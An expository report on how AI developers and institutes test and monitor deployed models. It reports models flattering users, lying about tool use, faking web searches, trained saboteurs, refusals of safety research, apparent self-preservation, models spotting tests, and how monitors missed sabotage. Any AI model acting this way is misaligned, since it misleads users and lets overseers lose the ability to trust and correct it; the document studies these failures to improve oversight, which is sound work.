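None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But nobody had written a test for sycophancy that an update had to pass. The hands-on testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style.

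OpenAI released the update after good results in automated evaluations and user trials, despite vague misgivings among some of its testers. It now calls this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting those results overrule its testers' impressions.

The user trial was a particularly poor check on sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of helping them, the trial results would still have looked good.

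Suppose users prefer 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones, so a favourable trial is weak evidence of sycophancy. Suppose also that testers find 60% of sycophantic updates slightly off, compared with 20% of sound ones. If an update gets both results, and the two are otherwise independent, an initial 5% chance of sycophancy rises to about 17%. That would justify a day of targeted tests, though perhaps not cancelling the release.

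These figures are invented, and OpenAI had little basis for estimating real ones. It had released only five major updates to GPT-4o, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

OpenAI also expected a "fairly subtle update". It had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks that together they may have caused the sycophancy by weakening the main training reward, which had limited it. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

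Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), it promised broader evaluations to find other problems. A sycophancy test mainly guards against a repeat of this failure, but letting testers' doubts block a release could help with failures that nobody has named yet, provided managers act on those doubts when the metrics are good.

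### How emotional reliance became a standard test

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the update was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. But the company had seen signs of emotional attachment much earlier.

OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Quartz reported that during early red-teaming and internal trials, OpenAI saw people use language that suggested they were forming a connection with the model. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed benign but were worth investigating further.

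By May 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of the release process. In October, about 14 months after the system card, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide would join its standard safety tests for future models. The delay came after the red team had found the warning sign, in deciding what the sign meant and whether to test for it, so the red team's coverage was not the main problem here.

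OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Based on its April figure of 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people. An evaluator could reasonably consider such attachment rare and still be wrong to leave it out of the test plan.

The estimate is uncertain because the signs OpenAI was looking for appeared in only 0.03% of messages. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages would produce more than three false alarms for every message that showed attachment. Experts also don't always agree about what counts as a bad reply. Clinicians who rated the model's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These difficulties may have contributed to the delay, since a release test needs a definition that people can apply consistently.

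On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, automated graders judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around cases where existing models had fallen short. The score is therefore weaker evidence about forms of reliance that staff had not yet noticed.

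Long conversations remained a weak point too. Two and a half years after Bing Chat, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) listed stronger safeguards in long conversations among the improvements the company was working on. By October, OpenAI had built a test from long conversations it had selected as likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it.

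### Replaying recent conversations

Evaluators can sample how people already use a model's predecessor instead of imagining how they might use the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method, which the company calls deployment simulation.

Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. AI auditors search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, finalize the instructions for the AI graders, and count how often each kind occurs, which gives them a forecast. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations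 and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, lying about the use of tools and encouraging emotional reliance. They measured error as

max(forecast/actual, actual/forecast),

so a forecast that is twice or half the true rate has an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2, as cases per 100,000 replies.

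| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. It also predicted that the problems in the last two rows would become rarer, but both became much more common. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, was about 21 times as common as predicted.

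Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. Those cases exclude emotional reliance and calculator hacking because OpenAI had no comparable results from difficult prompts. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour it tracked, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

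By the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better on average than an even simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Evaluators can't use it only for those 11, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. But a forecast that always predicts no change can never warn them of one, and they may accept some extra error elsewhere to get such warnings.

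OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, but the researchers registered forecasts twice. The first set, registered on 6 March 2026, before the release, did not clearly beat either the no-change rule (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected errors in the figures they used for comparison, although this made their own method look worse. The final advantage over the difficult prompts was modest (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation.

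Most of the largest errors seem to come from how the replays imitate the product. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, which removed any difference in what users had asked, the large errors remained. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed its replay software, so later forecasts may be better.

The replays also seem to solve much of the problem of models recognising tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of OpenAI's conventional tests.

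Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to predict. OpenAI therefore used another AI model to imitate the tools. It gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to pick out the real session from a pair and chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, so the method's accuracy for outside customers' agents is unknown.

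### Looking for failures in users' reactions

Replaying conversations requires a new model, but *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to search conversations that a released model has already had. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether the assistant did something that could have caused it. They explain each suspected failure with quotations and group similar failures.

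Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. One user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet but did not make clear whether it should remove individual cells or whole rows. The assistant chose whole rows, and the user lost all their data. In another case, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Either failure would be hard to spot from the assistant's reply alone, because the code ran and the promise sounded helpful.

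Doubling the chance of finding a violation makes a search more efficient, but it doesn't guarantee good coverage. Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere. A team that read only those conversations would miss about 82% of all violations.

Sheahan tested whether the method could reproduce known differences between models. The judges found that GPT-5 had more problems with its conversational tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched what users had said publicly. This check is useful, but it can't establish how many unknown failures the judges missed. Sheahan also tested judges on harmless and problematic conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 detected failures better than o3, which did better than o1. A company could therefore search old conversations again whenever it has a better judge.

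### Beliefs that remain in the sample

Both methods reduce the need to guess how people will use a model, but they still depend on several beliefs.

Past conversations reflect what people thought the old model could do. Heron's predecessor could not carry out a break-in, so its customers would rarely have asked for one. If Heron's developer replays a million of those conversations, it will have few chances to see that Heron can. Similarly, if Microsoft had replayed ordinary Bing searches through its chatbot in 2023, it would not have found two-hour conversations about personal matters.

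Williams and colleagues also tested the method on 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. That is surprisingly good for such old data, and it means outside researchers can use the method. However, GPT-5.4 and its predecessors were all chat assistants that people used in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

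Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues' list of 20 failures doesn't include sycophancy, though it includes encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions. If OpenAI had used this list to grade replayed conversations before the April 2025 update, the graders might have caught the most serious cases, but they would have counted ordinary flattery only if the auditors had already identified it as a new problem. The search for worsening moods could easily have missed it, because flattery tends to please people.

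A search based on users' reactions can also miss harm to third parties. In one of Sheahan's cases, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judges noticed it only because the user's message to the possible victim contained expressions of distress.

The open-ended audit in deployment simulation is the best protection against an incomplete list, but evidence for it is limited. OpenAI reports that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour that the company already knew about. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues infer that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the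 audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

Very rare harms may not appear in the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If 500 million people each had two conversations a week, that failure would still happen about 100 times a week. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe harms. As with the estimates of unseen failures from software testing, a larger sample helps only with situations the sampling can reach.

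Privacy limits which conversations evaluators can study. Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well choose the more private settings for the subjects they find most sensitive, such as emotional distress. If so, the sample would be weakest for one of the harms that OpenAI had been slow to test. Reading the excluded private conversations would violate users' choices, so evaluators need other evidence, such as studies with volunteers.

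### The state of monitoring practice

OpenAI's methods are more developed than those most organisations seem to have. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drawing on three workshops with more than 250 participants in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It found broad agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but few established methods or standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, or what to do when monitoring revealed something strange.

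Some participants raised the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. The survey may show this effect. Security made up a larger share of the research papers than of the workshop discussions, while human factors made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors, which include how people interact with a system and how it affects their behaviour, may be relatively neglected. Gaps include who uses a system, what they intend, how their behaviour changes over time, and how to monitor for sycophancy.

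This evidence shows what practitioners discuss but can't show how much harm they miss. The research papers may emphasise security because attacks are easier to define and measure, or because NIST's staff started from papers they already knew. Most workshop participants had an interest in monitoring, so organisations that do none probably had little input.

Rao and colleagues also describe practical obstacles that better methods alone won't remove. Monitoring costs money, and companies have few incentives to publish what they find. Developers often can't see how other companies use their models in products, and those companies can't inspect the models. Detailed records make it easier to understand a failure but also easier to identify the user.

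Complaints are an unreliable substitute for observation. One participant said people usually ignore automated requests for feedback, or that only unhappy users respond. A developer that relies on complaints would therefore hear from a user who lost a spreadsheet, but probably not from one who has come to depend on a chatbot and enjoys its company.

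## Trials of remedies: blinding, outside testers, recorded predictions and automated auditors

Replaying real conversations makes a test depend less on what evaluators expect users to do. Other remedies change who the evaluators are, what they know, or what they must write down before a test. Researchers have tried some of these in tests of AI models, but the best evidence for others comes from forensic science, medicine and intelligence analysis.

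| Remedy | Bias it mainly addresses | Evidence from AI evaluation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Interpretation | Experiments with AI judges | Small for scoring, large for red-teaming |
| Revealing context in stages | Interpretation | One indirect test on a monitor | A second reading |
| Outside testers | Scope | Public exercises without a comparison group | Recruiting people and checking findings |
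| Recorded predictions and expiry dates | Effort and interpretation | Some use, no trial | Staff time |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Interpretation | None | Training, and possibly accuracy |
| Automated auditors | Effort, and sometimes scope | Trials with planted behaviours | Computing and people to read transcripts |

### Hiding names and revealing context in stages

Blinding means withholding facts that could bias an assessor, such as a model's name or the result a team expects. This is easy when people are scoring replies, because someone can remove the models' names and shuffle the replies first. The medical trials with blinded and unblinded assessors suggest that blinding helps most when scoring requires judgement, but it can't help with a danger that nobody tested for.

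AI researchers already blind some automated judges. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. To test it, the researchers instructed Claude models to adopt ten odd traits, one at a time, and compared each altered model with its ordinary version. The AI models that ran and scored the conversations could not see these instructions. Their scores distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model turned out to promote itself about as much as the altered one. A judge that knew which version was supposed to be worse might have reported a difference anyway. But the researchers didn't run an unblinded version, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the blinding helped.

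Blinding is impossible for some research questions. For example, when Gupta and colleagues measured whether models favour themselves, they had to tell the evaluator which model it was testing. Even when a model's name is hidden, a judge can identify the model by its style.

Forensic scientists have a compromise called sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its details before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner also records any later change to that first analysis. The FBI adopted a version of the method after wrongly linking Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Its examiners had partly reasoned backwards, finding details in the crime-scene print after seeing them in Mayfield's.

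Evaluators could do the same with transcripts. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could also see the model's reasoning. A monitor could first record a verdict on the actions alone, then read the reasoning and record whether the verdict changed. Heron's analyst could likewise assess the strange connection before learning that Heron had failed the break-in test, so that managers would have two separate pieces of evidence instead of counting one twice. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on people who evaluate AI.

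Red-teamers are harder to blind because they choose attacks based on the model's languages, tools and safeguards, and on how its predecessor failed. Withholding all this information would remove some bias but also make them worse at finding problems.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) tried partial blinding in a public exercise. The organisers gave four models codenames "to prevent preconceived biases about models" (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025). They still had to match models to countries by language, and they told participants which kinds of harm to look for. The codenames could reduce the effect of a model's reputation, but not the effect of a narrow threat model. Every participant saw codenames, so there was no comparison group.

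### Adding people with different beliefs

Outside testers can identify dangers that are missing from a developer's list. Before the Singapore exercise, experts from nine Asian countries chose the kinds of bias that worried them most. Indian participants put caste first, South Koreans included physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants described bias against younger people. The organisers added a category for local problems like these, and 9.5% of the accepted findings fell into it.

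In November 2024, 54 experts took part in person and flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The following month, 308 people took part online and flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887. Participants were told to behave like ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks, so these findings suggest that bias was easy to find in everyday use.

The detailed percentages are harder to interpret. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted findings from the in-person event, but the report doesn't give the number of attempts in each language, and some participants may have been more fluent in their own language than in English. 86.1% of the findings needed only a single prompt, but the scoring encouraged this by awarding three points for success with one prompt and one point for success with three.

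Checking the findings was the hardest part of IMDA's project. IMDA reports that red-teamers and annotators had their own preconceptions about bias, and that acceptance rates varied significantly between countries and languages. More varied testers can therefore widen an exercise's scope while making its results harder to interpret. One way to avoid this is to use tasks with a clear right answer. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a follow-up in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden data from simulated apps. In English, one participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract an app's secret. In Khmer, the same app revealed it as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words. The organisers selected this single example, but it fits what Gaikwad found with translated requests.

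The United States held a broader exercise in autumn 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that 457 people enrolled to test three systems, for instance by trying to get a meal planner to give harmful advice. The organisers then drew the red team for an in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. This probably made the team more skilled, but it may also have made it less varied, because its members had all done well under the same rules.

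None of these exercises compared the outsiders' findings with those of the developers' own red teams, so they can't show how many failures only the outsiders found. Organisers could estimate this with a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. If one team finds n₁ kinds of failure, another finds n₂, and m kinds appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

Suppose Heron's own team finds 20 kinds of failure and outsiders find 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they share a threat model, their findings will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. Heron's developer should therefore choose outsiders who have not seen its list.

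Researchers can also assess testers by giving them a model with a known flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only interact with the model and did not find it. The difference in access probably explains the result, but because only one team had limited access, skill or luck could also explain it.

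Such blind auditing games are among the few tests that can measure how often human evaluators miss a danger. They are also expensive, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Players also have good reason to think there is something to find, so they may search much longer than a team auditing a trusted model before release.

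### Writing down what would change the conclusion

Heron's evaluators could have written this before the break-in test: "We expect no successes in five attempts. If Heron completes two of the four stages, we will spend another week on elicitation." Heron's fourth attempt would have triggered that rule, and the team would have had to keep working or explain why it was stopping. A recorded prediction can therefore reduce bias in how hard evaluators test and how they interpret the results, but it doesn't help with dangers the plan omits.

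The evidence on recording predictions in advance comes mostly from other fields. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart disease treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. From 2000, researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, and 2 of 25 trials found a significant benefit. Other things changed too, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat. Anne Scheel and colleagues found a similar gap in psychology. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for papers accepted this way, so less bias may not explain the whole gap.

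AI evaluators have begun to record forecasts. OpenAI registered its first predictions of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour, and without that record its later result could have looked stronger than it was. But nobody has compared evaluation teams that record predictions with teams that don't. Writing down an expected result might even make some people more attached to it.

A recorded belief can also be set to expire. Heron's evaluators might decide that their judgement about internet access lapses with each new version, or whenever someone adds a tool or raises the token budget. AISI's new rule on internet access works similarly. Tying expiry to model changes makes more sense than using a calendar date, because a new version can make a belief wrong immediately. But if a test plan rests on 30 assumptions and each takes an hour to review, every new version adds 30 hours of work, and busy staff may renew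 them all without reviewing them. There are no trials of this practice in AI evaluation. Stating the assumptions openly would at least let outsiders notice a careless renewal.

### Comparing several explanations

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists several explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For Heron's strange connection, the list might include a misconfigured tool, a customer's instruction and an attempted break-in.

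Trials of the technique have had mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience of analysis. In a later experiment, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or work as they liked. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

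In a related analysis, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their final probabilities. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. So Heron's developer might gain more from asking several people for separate estimates than from having one person fill in a table. But averaging can't correct a mistake that all the estimators share. Nobody has tried either method on AI evaluators.

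### How automated auditors get their ideas

Automated auditors can try many more situations than people can. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation or behaviour to test, called a seed instruction. An auditor model plans a conversation, plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can go back to an earlier point to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery, so that people can read the most worrying cases first.

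In a pilot, Petri tested 14 models with 111 seeds, which Anthropic acknowledged were too few to explore many unusual behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and recommended basing seeds on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Anthropic also tried draft seeds on older models that misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find seeds that work, but it could favour problems that older models already had.

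When seeds were vague, the auditor filled the gaps with implausible details, which could reveal to the target that it was being tested. Adding background information helped, as did a program that asked the auditor to rewrite unrealistic messages. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. However, they also made opportunities to misbehave less prominent, and some models missed them. An evaluator who saw only those models' lower scores for taking drastic action without being asked could wrongly conclude that they had become safer.

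In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as independent of any AI company. A new developer doesn't necessarily bring new ideas about what to test, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* still comes with more than 170 built-in seeds.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested how such a list affects later investigation. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times. The investigator worked alone in one condition, and in another it could also read Petri's results from 106 seeds. Those seeds covered a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many involving sabotage. The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs without Petri's results and 30.9% with them.

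The investigator relied too heavily on what Petri had found. When it read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri. This is close to an experiment on inherited beliefs, because the same investigator examined the same models with and without Petri's findings. The overall difference is small, and 16 runs on the same model aren't fully independent, so the change in how the investigator searched is stronger evidence than the lower success rate.

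Petri's results also helped with some behaviours. The table gives the success rates for two of them. The last three rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that runs succeed independently.

| Investigators | Model defers to users who are wrong | Model withholds information to protect animals |
|---|---|---|
| One without Petri's results | 27% | 94% |
| One with Petri's results | 64% | 58% |
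| Two without | 46% | Nearly 100% |
| Two with | 87% | 82% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% |

A team that doesn't know which behaviour it faces would do well to use one of each. Human teams could do this with little effort by keeping earlier reports from one tester until they have finished a first search.

The AI model that writes the scenarios also matters. Bloom turns a description of one behaviour into many scenarios, runs them and scores the results. When Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write questions for a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others did. The model that conducts the conversation can also affect the result. With Claude Opus 4.1 and other models in this role, one altered model scored about 6 points higher than its ordinary version for becoming increasingly peppy. With GPT-5,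 the gap was about 1 point. A developer that always uses the same auditor could therefore miss a behaviour even after thousands of runs, because every run has the same weakness.

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) generate test cases from an agent's tools instead of a list of harms. Their program, SafeAudit, works out sequences in which an agent might use its tools and how each could go wrong. For example, an agent might find two people with the same name and pay the wrong one without checking. To see whether existing tests covered such failures, they turned the failures in three published benchmarks into safety rules and gave those rules to the agents. More than 20% of SafeAudit's cases still produced unsafe behaviour.

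This is a rare attempt to count the failures that an existing test suite misses. But the 20% is a share of the cases SafeAudit generated, not of everything that could go wrong. Some agents may also have failed to apply a relevant rule, and an AI judge decided what was unsafe. Chen and colleagues put the share of new failure patterns at about 11%. Their main experiments used small, inexpensive, older models, so newer ones may follow the rules better.

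### An automated auditor in a blind game

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would catch a model trying to harm the company. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two without that training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds. A human auditor who did not know which models were saboteurs classified all five correctly within a two-hour limit.

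Coin flips would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time, but the auditor also found clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs. Petri's overall report identified only one of them. Petri had usually caught the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, for example, the overall average is only about 2.07.

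The auditor found many of the incriminating transcripts by sorting for bizarre behaviour. A category that broad can catch problems nobody has named, if someone reads the results. This game was easier than a real audit might be, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide and the auditor knew to look for sabotage. But the models were also unusually prone to other misbehaviour, which made the automated part harder. Treutlein and colleagues think Petri would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if they had been compared with Anthropic's normal product.

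### The UK institute's sabotage tests

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) combined an automated auditor with a specific threat model. They tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They built each scenario by choosing the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research could change the model itself, and whether a person was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as the auditor.

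Beliefs about the models shaped these choices. The team based some of the research purposes on behaviour it had seen in earlier versions of two of the models, such as attempts at self-preservation. This directed effort towards plausible problems, but it also made the tests more likely to revisit ones the team already knew about.

The instructions affected the auditor too. One line gave its ultimate goal as "to find misalignment". In scenarios meant to be harmless, this sometimes led the auditor to change the task. For instance, a request to improve a model's mathematics became a request to make the model do pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and some models refused. A mistaken belief that a model is misbehaving can therefore create misleading evidence. When the researchers removed that line and related text, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused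 slightly more often.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a subset and judged all of those to be false alarms. The researchers also noticed, without looking for it, that two of the models often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format descriptions of the scenarios for the study.

AISI also made the simulated workplace more realistic. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell AISI's simulations from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise, mostly because they involved unusually sensitive work. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, or in response to a trigger they didn't test.

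They also acknowledge that they covered a limited set of research tasks and only one route to harm. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* promises a wider range of scenarios, which would improve the scope. But the study also lacked a model known to commit sabotage, so the AI grader was hard to adjust and the detection probability was unknown. Anthropic's three saboteur models could fill that gap if AISI ran its own scenarios on them without telling the transcript readers which models they were.
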